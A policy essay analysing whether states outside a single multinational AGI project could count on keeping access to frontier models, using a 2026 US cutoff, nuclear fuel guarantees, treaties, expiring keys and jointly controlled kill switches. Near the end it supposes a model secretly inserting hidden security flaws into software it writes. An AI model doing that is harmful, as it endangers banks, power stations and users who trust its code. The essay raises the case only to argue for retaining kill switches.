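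Rivals reduce this danger too. If three-quarters of the people who might misuse a model could do the same harm with a competitor's, cutting off one supplier prevents only a quarter of the damage. In the 1% case, g falls from 200 to 50, and even the state-run supplier keeps serving. Anthropic used a version of this argument in June 2026 when it showed that other companies' models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. A sole supplier could not make that argument, because a cutoff would keep the capability from foreign users. Those users would therefore be more likely to lose access in a security scare, even if the supplier had no wish to exploit them.

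## How far the commercial record applies to a single AGI project

Nobody has a monopoly on advanced AI today, but several researchers have drawn up plans for a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do. Under these plans, a single project would keep the model weights, and other countries would depend on whatever it provided. The plans are therefore a better guide than any company's terms of service to what such a project might promise a country outside it.

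### What the plans offer outsiders

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that only one highly secure facility be allowed to develop advanced AI. Countries would join by treaty and ban anyone on their territory from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. In return they would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on to one more country. If the consortium could make general-purpose systems safe, members would later share the income from them too.

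Most members would have no part in the advanced research, so a small member would be in nearly the same position as a non-member. The proposal does not discuss withdrawing benefits, but under it members would deny advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out or break the rules. A country that fell out with the consortium would therefore find it harder to build a substitute.

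*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a looser body, a "Frontier AI Collaborative", that would acquire or develop AI systems and give other countries a legitimate way to use them.

The research group Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) is based on the organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. MacAskill and Hadshar write that Intelsat's members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data in exchange for their money. They leave how to share AGI's benefits and enforce promises to later work.

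Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) supplies many of these details and includes a draft treaty, though it is work in progress and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could buy in. Those that stayed out but remained "in good standing" would get cheap, restricted API access, a share of the profits and the right to trade in AI products. A country that trained very large models without permission or attacked a member would lose its good standing and all of these benefits at once.

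In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) consider any country that leads in AI, whether or not it has a monopoly. They compare sharing computing power, money and access to models. They warn that a deal could start out favourable but turn coercive once the recipient's economy and public services relied on the models, because the supplier's government could then threaten to revoke access.

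### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on such a project can be put like this:

1. Whoever runs the servers can stop the service.
2. Providers and governments have stopped it before, even for friendly countries.
3. Their motives for doing so would persist under a single project.
4. The restraints on them would be weaker.

An outsider state's access would therefore be insecure, meaning that the state could not count on keeping it, even though a cutoff might be unlikely in any given year.

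### Who could switch it off

Under metered access, the claim about servers is true almost by definition. However, a multinational project might divide control so that no single government could stop the model, and Forethought's 2026 plan goes some way towards this. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres.

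These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. They do much less for outside countries. Four founders could keep the weights locked by refusing to cooperate, and if each government could use the kill switches alone, nine governments could end the service instead of one. The project could also cut off a single country without any of these measures, by no longer accepting its credentials.

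The claim fails for some of what an outsider would receive. If MAGIC released the formula for a cancer drug, it could not take the formula back. In a cutoff, a state that received mostly finished results would lose only future ones, while a state whose tax office ran on the project's model would also lose the work the model did there.

### Whether friendly countries have really lost access

Most countries have never lost access to everything a supplier sells. The blocks that went that far fell mainly on China and other places the suppliers had never agreed to serve. But in June 2026 every country Anthropic served lost access to the company's two newest models, so nearly all countries have been partly cut off once.

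The claim about friendly countries therefore rests largely on one order, which lasted less than three weeks and did not target any particular country. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the objection that the order was an aberration, and reply that governments tend to reuse a policy tool once they have shown that it works. They cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems, and a June 2026 executive order that created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release.

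That evidence is weaker than it looks, because review before release could make sudden withdrawals rarer. Officials who have already tested a model have less reason to be alarmed by it three days after launch. They can also keep it from foreigners from the start, as the staged release of GPT-5.6 suggested. The new process may well replace some cutoffs with delays.

The lack of a target is little comfort, because a hospital that can't process its scans has the same backlog whether or not anyone meant to harm it. The short duration is more reassuring, but it partly reflects what was at stake for Anthropic. The 19 days were also bearable because customers still had an older model that was almost as good, and an outsider state might have nothing comparable to go back to.

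### Which motives would carry over

Suppliers and governments have cut off users to stop them from copying a model, to keep it from firms that a hostile government could pressure, and to prevent misuse. For a project with no competitors, copying would matter less commercially but more politically, since a country that distilled the project's model might use the result to start the rival programme that the project exists to prevent.

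Fear of misuse would probably grow with the model's abilities. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. After the June order, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* concluded that the government, not companies, would now decide which models are too dangerous. In a state-run project, officials would make the same decision with no company to argue, as Anthropic did, that the danger was minor.

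A project without rivals could also be more patient, which is a good reason to expect fewer alarms. MAGIC's facility would expand its models' abilities only after proving the existing ones safe. It would have no competitor's launch to beat, so it would be less likely to release a model and regret it days later. But tests miss some problems, so the project might still have to withdraw a model. It could then take its time restoring the model, because no competitor would be attracting its users in the meantime.

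Some motives and dangers would weaken or disappear. A few observers saw the June order as revenge on Anthropic, and a government would have no such reason to punish its own project. Woodward and Rogoyski call today's AI companies commercially fragile because they depend on investors' confidence. A project funded by several governments would be less likely to cut off a country for lack of money.

In the commercial cases, suppliers wanted to keep a model away from someone, but in Forethought's 2026 plan, losing access is also a punishment that helps enforce the ban on rival projects. A published rule is fairer than a sudden cutoff by letter, and a state could expect to keep its access by obeying the rule.

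But under the draft treaty, a state also loses standing for cyber attacks "or other aggressive action" against a member. Suppose hackers shut down the port of Rotterdam, the Dutch government blames a neighbour of one of its allies, and the accused government denies involvement. The members would have to vote on whether to believe the denial, and the accused state would have no vote.

### The restraint that rivals provide

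CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, wrote that European and Asian customers were responding to the June order by turning to "less erratic sources", including Chinese open-weight models that no country can suddenly ban. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* likewise predicted that some countries might choose Chinese AI. Neither source measured how many customers left. Even so, the prospect of losing customers gives Washington a reason to be careful before issuing another such order.

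The alternatives to American models have become fairly good. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and British and American government testers tested it in a simulated attack on a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. A state that lost American models could still do this kind of work, but less well.

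Both MAGIC and Forethought's plan would close off much of this escape, because they forbid large training runs outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. A fixed limit would loosen over time as methods improved. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. Four years contain six such periods, so a training run at the limit would by then be worth

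2⁶ × 10²⁷ = 6.4 × 10²⁸

operations with today's methods. That would allow quite a strong fallback. But the draft treaty lets the project change the limit, and Hausenloy and colleagues want theirs to fall over time. The project would thus decide how good an outsider's substitute could become, a power that no AI company has over its customers.

Private companies are also restrained by their own government, which can overrule them. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* notes that a government can monitor a company that is becoming too powerful and take it over if necessary, but a government-run project has no such authority above it. This power over companies can also hurt foreign customers, whom the government cut off in June 2026.

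### Whether a treaty would be stronger than terms of service

A company can rewrite its terms on its own, as Anthropic did in 2025. A treaty is a promise between governments, and breaking it damages a state's reputation in other negotiations, so a treaty would give an outsider a safeguard that no API customer has had.

Dennis and colleagues doubt that such promises count for much, because usually no court can enforce them. Their example is the United Nations target for rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, which only five of 31 countries met in 2023. The target is a political pledge, though, and states might take a ratified treaty more seriously.

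Forethought's draft treaty makes access conditional on good standing, so the members could cut a country off without breaking it. The draft is also temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Intelsat also began with interim agreements, in 1964, and the permanent ones took effect in 1973. The delay helped America's partners. As both sides had expected, the US share of the votes fell from 60.1% to a maximum of 40%, because the American lead in satellites was shrinking. With AGI the lead might grow instead, as Forethought acknowledges. Outsiders would then negotiate their permanent terms after they had come to depend on the service, when they had less bargaining power than at the start.

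### How much a vote would be worth

A multinational project might give other countries a say in who loses access. A state with a real say would not be an outsider in the sense used here, so the objection is in effect that there would be fewer outsiders. Intelsat's larger members did have some say. Under the interim agreements, important decisions needed at least 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American ones, so some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that much, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

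In the 2026 plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would hold a combined 15%, and newcomers could buy 23%. The remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing. These shares probably carry no vote, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

That leaves at most 90 points with votes. Deciding whether a country is in good standing takes two-thirds, or 60 points, so the United States would need eight more. Companies may buy shares too, but they get no vote. If they bought 12 of the 23 points on offer, only 78 voting points would remain, and the American share would be

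52 / 78 = 2/3

The United States could then remove a country's standing by itself. As a safeguard, the plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out.

Restoring a country's standing would also need two-thirds. The United States could block that alone in every version, because the other members could not reach 60 points without it. Readmitting an outsider might therefore be even harder than expelling it, which might already be hard.

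The voting rule would still be an improvement on June 2026, when one cabinet secretary could act by letter. Nine governments need time to agree, and a country that heard about the debate would have some warning. For the improvement to hold, the treaty would have to bar the United States from using its own export laws against the half of the data centres on its soil, and the draft does not mention this.

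### Whether the project would need outsiders' goodwill

The best objection to the claim about weaker restraints may be that a single project would have more to fear from angry outsiders than a company does. Forethought wants countries outside the project to benefit from it so that they have less reason to steal the weights, spy, or race to build their own AGI. Cutting a country off would give it more reason to do these things. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* also describes how other states might threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for chipmaking, to get the weights themselves.

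This restraint could be powerful, but it protects only states that can do the project serious harm. China could race against the project, and a nuclear power could make threats. Most of the countries that matter for making chips would be founders rather than outsiders. The exception is Taiwan, whose factories are currently irreplaceable. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Its leverage might not last, since the United States could build its own chip industry or acquire enough chips.

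Portugal or Kenya could do none of this. Their access would depend on the project's good intentions or on its members' wish to look legitimate. Premise 4 is therefore true for most outsiders but doubtful for the few strongest, which are also the most likely to alarm the project.

### What a handful of cases can prove

One cutoff is enough to prove that a government can remove its allies' access within hours, but it can't show how often governments will do so. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, describe the June order as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. More such orders may follow, or it may remain the only one. Woodward and Rogoyski say that they are generalising from a single case, deliberately but with caution.

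The known cases are also a poor sample, because people heard about them when something dramatic happened. If an official drafts a cutoff order and a colleague talks him out of it, there is usually no news story, so the public record makes governments look more eager to cut off access than they are.

Other gaps have the opposite effect. OpenAI disclosed its suspension of Alibaba's users only after a newspaper asked, and other suspensions may remain undisclosed because nobody has asked about them. There is also no cutoff to record when a country gives in to pressure. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as one of the conditions of its AI partnership with the United States. It is unclear whether anyone threatened to withhold access, but a list of cutoffs would omit the case either way because the partnership continued.

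The government's motives are also uncertain, and the argument assumes that they would carry over to a single project. Anthropic said the June order gave no specific details of the security concern. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* noted that the report of a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos came from a single source. The case is a good precedent for a single project if officials mainly feared misuse, but a bad one if they mainly wanted to punish Anthropic.

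### What a fair count would need

A fair estimate would start by counting every country each provider served in each year, including years without a cutoff. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that three providers each served 150 countries for three years, making 9 provider-years and 1,350 country-years of service. Suppose also that the only cutoff was one order that withdrew one provider's newest models from all 150 countries it served.

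| What counts as a cutoff | Cases | Yearly rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the newest models, each country counted separately | 150 of 1,350 | 11% | 9–13% |
| Loss of the newest models, each decision counted once | 1 of 9 | 11% | 0.3–48% |
| Loss of all of a provider's models | 0 of 9 | 0% | 0–34% |

The range in the top row is far too narrow because it treats the 150 losses as independent, when a single letter caused them all. Counting the decision once gives the same rate and a valid range, but that range is so wide that it is almost useless. The bottom row shows that even a perfect record over so few years would not rule out a substantial risk.

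If a state relied on a foreign model for twenty years, its chance of at least one cutoff would be about 6% if the yearly risk stayed at 0.3%, and about 90% if it stayed at 11%.

A real count of cutoffs would need dated copies of each provider's list of supported countries, because the current list does not show which countries the provider has removed. Researchers would have to decide in advance how long a country must lose access for it to count as a cutoff, and whether losing one model is enough. They should also calculate separate rates for American allies, neutral countries and rivals, since Britain could learn very little from an average that included China.

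The hardest records to find would be those of orders that officials considered and dropped, requests that companies refused, and threats that worked. Only governments and providers have these records, and both have reasons to keep them private. More years of data would also help, but only in estimating the risk from suppliers that have competitors, since every provider in the count would have had competitors.

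## Ways to guarantee access and how such guarantees have held

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France on 15 June 2026, three days after the US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Washington had ended the other six governments' access to the best American models in one evening, and they wanted some assurance about future access.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president and the summit's host, said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but he called their response "strictly nationalist". He also warned that US companies could lose value if they switched off access, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026). He said France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that the order had "clarified the stakes".

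Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, attended as a guest and was less direct. In his speech, published by PMIndia, he did not mention the order. He argued that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all countries are, so democracies should have access to frontier models to protect their critical infrastructure. He did not address what would happen if India were given access and later cut off. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, thought nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they didn't "build out and diversify" (Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026)).

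### The trusted partners plan

At the opening dinner, several delegations raised a possible way round the order with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The US government would let selected "trusted partners" use advanced American models, mainly for cyber defence. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a diplomat who said the partners could be countries or companies.

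If France were the partner, the French government could presumably decide which hospitals and power companies used the model, whereas if the partners were companies, the US government would choose them one at a time. European leaders wanted Europe as a whole to count as a partner, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, though Anthropic could not have granted an exception to a government order.

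The leaders committed to share data, carry out impartial evaluations and develop common standards for assessing models (quoted in Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). None of those commitments gives anyone access to a model, but Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks.

The first trusted partners Lutnick named on 26 June were all American. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Meanwhile, some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could not use (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after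 US order*, 2026).

ENISA received Mythos 5 about three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations, so the EU was getting the previous version. While it waited, the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The EU's access improved over the summer, but nobody had promised it would last. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access whenever it saw fit.

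The White House developed its own version of the scheme as part of a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The executive order behind the framework, issued ten days before the cutoff, lets the US government preview models before any trusted partner and makes the threshold for a covered model classified (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). Officials showed the framework to large AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a partner. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the administration would not publish the list of partners.

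CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in September. American companies were by then competing for places on the list, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes their confusion about the programme. If companies with offices in Washington could not work out who was on the list, a ministry in Rome had little chance of knowing whether Italy might join it or what would get Italy removed.

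US senators had warned in August, in the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), that customers would plan around models the government could restrict without notice, and that allies might doubt whether American systems would be available when needed. The trusted partners plan does little to remove that doubt, because the US administration alone decides who is trusted and can change its mind. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out that the plan ranks allies, since one may get broad access and another very little.

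### Britain's early testing rights

Britain already had something like trusted status. Leading developers had been letting its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, test their models before release. The arrangement was voluntary and also helped the developers, because the institute found problems they could fix before launch.

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

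A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Asked why, the official answered, "Because they're American companies." *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report and that Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access as quickly as possible.

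On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, so developers could again share models with the institute before release. The administration and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The episode was much milder than a cutoff. The institute lost early access to new models for a few weeks, and no British hospital or company lost a service as a result. But stopping the tests took even less pressure than in June. The White House made a request and Anthropic apparently complied, without a licence requirement or a letter threatening penalties. Britain had no say, even though it is one of America's closest allies and was offering expert testing in return. Its usefulness may have helped to get the decision reversed, although Washington's reasons don't appear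 in the reports.

### The fuel for Tarapur

Governments have made each other promises about nuclear fuel for much longer. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur on the coast north of Mumbai. India agreed to buy all the station's enriched uranium from the United States and to accept inspections to ensure that none of it went into weapons. General Electric built the two reactors, which began operating commercially in 1969.

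In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, not from Tarapur's fuel, but the test alarmed Congress, which passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978. After a grace period, the Act barred fuel exports to countries like India unless they opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused, since this condition was not in the agreement under which the United States had promised it fuel fifteen years earlier.

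India kept receiving fuel for a time because several American institutions had to agree to stop it. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license two shipments, totaling about 38 tons, but President Carter overruled it. Congress could still block the shipments if both chambers voted to do so. The House of Representatives voted to block them, 298 to 98, but the Senate declined, 48 to 46, and India received the fuel.

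Another fight of that kind would probably have ended the shipments. In 1982 President Reagan and Indira Gandhi, then India's prime minister, agreed that France would take over as supplier under the inspection terms of the 1963 agreement. France supplied Tarapur until that agreement expired in 1993, but not afterward, because it had adopted the same rule about inspecting all sites. China took over as supplier in 1995, and Russia in 2001.

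The promise itself did little to keep the reactors running. India argued that if the United States broke the agreement, India would no longer have to accept inspections at Tarapur and could extract plutonium from the used fuel there, which gave Washington a strong reason to find a replacement. Other countries could also make suitable fuel, and a reactor can run for about a year on the fuel already loaded, which left time to negotiate. A user of metered AI has no such stock and would need a replacement the same day.

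India had this history in mind when it negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States, which took effect in 2008. The United States agreed to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to guard against interruptions over the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies still stopped, the two governments would call on other suppliers, such as France, Russia and Britain. President George W. Bush told Congress that these fuel assurances were political commitments and not legally binding. The reserve would probably be worth more to India than the assurances, because suppliers cannot cut off fuel already stored in India.

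### A bank of last resort

States that fear losing their fuel supplier have had another option since 2019, a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, owns the reserve and keeps it at a metallurgical plant. It can hold up to 90 tonnes, roughly one full load of fuel for a large reactor. Donors including the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American foundation, contributed about $150 million.

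A member state can buy from the bank if it meets these conditions:

- Its supply has been interrupted and it can't get uranium on the market, from another state or by any other means.
- It has an agreement in force that opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to the agency's inspectors.
- The agency's most recent findings show no diversion of nuclear material.
- The agency's governing board is not considering any problem with its inspections.

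The buyer pays the market price in advance, and the agency uses the money to refill the bank. The agency's director general decides whether a state meets the conditions, so the supplier that caused the interruption has no veto over the sale. That supplier may still have some influence, because the board consists of governments and an unfriendly one could raise a complaint about inspections just when the state needs uranium. The bank is in Kazakhstan, which is landlocked, so the uranium must cross another country to reach most buyers. A manufacturer must then turn it into fuel that fits the particular reactor.

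India would fail the inspection condition, so the bank would not have solved the dispute over Tarapur. The bank protects states that follow the rules and lose their supplier for some other reason. It is also small, given that the world has more than 400 power reactors. If a major supplier stopped serving several countries at once, the bank could fuel one large reactor for about three years or a few reactors for about one year.

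An AI version of the uranium bank would need a working copy of the model, and enough computers to run it, held by a body that the supplier does not control. It could not store answers instead, because nobody knows what users will need to ask. The body could use release conditions similar to the uranium bank's. It would cost far more than the uranium bank, because it would have to maintain computers that might sit idle for years. It would also need each new version of the model before the old one became useless.

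### Contracts and treaties

These guarantees are easier to compare by asking who would have to agree before access stops. In June 2026 it took one cabinet secretary.

Under a contract with penalties, a supplier can still cut off service on its own if it is willing to pay them. Customers now have weak legal remedies, but a state could ask for a deposit that it could collect without suing. Suppose the supplier places $50 million with a bank in a neutral country, and the bank pays it to the state if the service is down for more than a week. The supplier would then lose money if it cut off the state to earn an extra $30 million by selling the computing power to someone else.

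The deposit does not restrain the supplier's government, which loses no money when it orders a cutoff. It might even make a cutoff easier to order, since officials could say that the foreign customer had been compensated.

A treaty binds the government and can require it to consult, give notice or get another party's consent, but domestic law may still allow the government to break it. In American law, a later Act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty inside the United States, though the country remains in breach of the treaty internationally. This problem affected the Tarapur agreement. Ending access against the terms of a treaty might therefore require Congress and the president to act together, which is more public and much harder than sending a letter from the Commerce Department.

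A treaty's weak point is more likely to be its conditions, such as the "good standing" that one proposal for a multinational project requires. The treaty could let an outside arbiter decide whether a state has met them, and require service to continue until the arbiter rules. The director general of the IAEA has a similar role in the uranium bank. A supplier would probably accept an arbiter for payment disputes but resist one for security disputes, where the state that depends on the service most needs one.

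### Servers on the user's soil

A state could ask the supplier to run the model in a data centre inside its borders. The US government is encouraging exports that could include such arrangements through the American AI Exports Program, which will offer selected groups of companies financing and preferential export licences. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) predicts that the program's design will affect European debates about access to frontier models. Chatham House notes that OpenAI is involved in data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates.

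The supplier would not want to hand over readable weights, so it could send them encrypted. Before a machine can use them, its chips must prove to the supplier's key server that they are running approved software. The server then sends a key that works only inside a protected part of the chip and expires after a set time. The state can enter and guard the data centre, but it can't read the weights or renew the key.

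The supplier or its government still has the legal and technical power to end access without asking anyone, but the cutoff takes longer. If each key lasts 90 days and the supplier renews it every 30, between 60 and 90 days of service remain when the supplier stops renewing. The shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so a state with such an arrangement would have kept the model throughout. This works only if the machines can run without a connection to the supplier. If they must check in every hour, housing them locally adds almost no protection.

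The arrangement can also fail gradually. A model that receives no updates stays vulnerable to newly discovered jailbreaks, and replacements for broken chips may have to come from the same country as the model. The supplier's government may also object before the machines arrive. The United States would have firmer legal grounds for requiring a licence than it has for remote use, because the weights would leave the country, even if encrypted. A state might therefore gain two months' warning of a cutoff but give the United States a clearer right to refuse the whole deal.

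Transferring the weights in usable form would end metered access altogether, because the state could then run the model without the supplier.

### A switch under joint control

Several states could share control of the shutdown command, so that no government could use it alone. Cryptography makes part of this fairly easy. Software can split a key into three parts, any two of which can reconstruct it, and carry out a shutdown command only after two governments have supplied their parts.

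Electricity is harder to share, because if all the servers are in Texas, the US government can send someone to turn them off, whatever the software requires. The partners would have to put servers in each country and build more of them than they normally need. If two of three governments must agree to end the service, the other two sites must be able to carry the full load when one host pulls out. Each site then needs half the capacity required for the full load, so the partners must build one and a half times what a single owner would. If all three must agree, any one site must be able to serve everybody, and the partners need three times the capacity.

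The voting rule also affects how easily the partners can stop a model for good reasons. Suppose each of three governments has a 10% chance in a given year of wanting to cut off a particular outsider for a bad reason. Suppose also that, if the model turned out to be dangerous, each would have a 90% chance of recognising this and voting to stop it in time. If they decide independently, the rules compare as follows:

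| Who can stop the service | Chance of an unjustified cutoff | Chance of stopping a dangerous model in time |
|---|---|---|
| One government alone | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of the three | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Only all three together | 0.1% | 72.9% |

With these invented numbers, requiring two votes makes both an unjustified cutoff and a failure to stop a dangerous model less likely than leaving the decision to one government. Requiring unanimity almost removes the risk of an unjustified cutoff, but a dangerous model would keep running in more than a quarter of cases.

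It is doubtful that allied governments would vote independently on a cutoff. They read much of the same intelligence, and a powerful government can pressure the others. If there are three governments and two always vote with the strongest, every voting rule gives the same result as letting the strongest decide alone. Three governments with different interests would protect outsiders better than nine that usually follow Washington, so who the partners are matters as much to outsiders as how many votes a cutoff needs.

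### Something the supplier needs

When supplier and customer depend on each other, the supplier can still end access but would harm itself by doing so. India had some of this protection at Tarapur, because the United States wanted inspections there to continue. Minerals and the Dutch machines that make advanced chips are more obvious examples today.

Macron sought this kind of leverage before Evian by holding a call with China's leadership. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies interpreted the call as an effort to show Washington that Europe had other potential partners. *‘Making China the elephant in the room’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which reports Pearl's view, also describes Europe's dependence on Chinese minerals, so Europe would be bargaining with one country it depends on by moving closer to another.

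European governments then gave up a chance to bargain for access, or perhaps never thought they had one. In late June, while Washington was still restricting their access to models, the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for the AI industry. Axios' account does not mention any promise of access in return, though the Europeans may have got something else they wanted. A state that has agreed to supply something unconditionally cannot as easily threaten to withhold it.

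Retaliation may also take effect too slowly. A supplier can cut off a model within hours, but a ban on exporting chipmaking machines may not hurt for months, because factories already have the machines they use. The retaliating country might do well in a long dispute but would give in first in a short one, particularly if its hospitals had stopped working. Its government must also be able to control the exporter. If the product it threatens to withhold contains American parts or technology, the US government may have some legal power over it as well.

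### Why a supplier would want to keep the switch

A guarantee of access that no one could override would be a bad idea, even for most foreign users. If a supplier discovered that its model had been adding hidden security flaws to the software it writes, users would want the supplier to stop the model as fast as possible, because every hour of service would put more flaws into banks and power stations. Chatham House includes "kill switches" for models among the technical measures that countries need to manage shared risks from AI.

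The risk of misuse gives suppliers another reason to keep the power to withdraw access. In June 2026 American officials feared that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of Anthropic's models. Anthropic itself requires organisations to apply for access to Mythos, which lacks some of the safeguards that let anyone use Fable, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A supplier that could never remove an approved organisation would approve fewer of them, so some outsiders have access only because the supplier can withdraw it.

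Neither a dangerous fault in a model nor misuse of it justifies a general power to cut off countries. If a version has a dangerous fault, the supplier should withdraw it from all users, including those in its own country, and return them to the previous version. Misuse usually involves a particular organisation, whose account the supplier can suspend. An agreement could let the supplier take either step immediately but require other parties' consent before it cuts off a whole country.

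A supplier might abuse the first of these powers by inventing a fault. It would then have to withdraw the model from its own citizens too, and they would complain, as American customers did in June 2026. A state-run project could get around this check by secretly keeping the withdrawn version for its own ministries, so outsiders would need some way to inspect what those ministries were using. A government that uses the model to attack others is a harder case. Suspending one ministry may only move the attacks to another, and cutting off the whole country might then be justified. An outside arbiter would take time to establish who was responsible, and the attacks could continue in the meantime.

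The five devices differ in how much of the power to stop a dangerous model they leave intact:

| Device | Who would have to agree to a country's cutoff | How fast the supplier could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with penalties | The supplier or its government | At once, and without a penalty if the contract says so |
| Treaty | The supplier's government, perhaps with its legislature | At once, if the treaty has an emergency clause |
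| Local servers with expiring keys | The supplier or its government | After 60 to 90 days in the example above |
| Joint switch, two votes of three | Two governments | When two governments agree |
| Mutual dependence | The supplier's government, at a cost to itself | At once, unless it fears retaliation |

Local servers do worst here, because the delay that protects the state from an unjustified cutoff also keeps a dangerous model running. Keys that expire sooner would reduce the danger but shorten the state's warning of a cutoff by the same amount. The state could instead agree to switch the machines off itself when the supplier reports a fault and shows its evidence. It would then have to judge that evidence quickly, probably with the help of a body like Britain's AI Security Institute, which would need to have tested the model beforehand.
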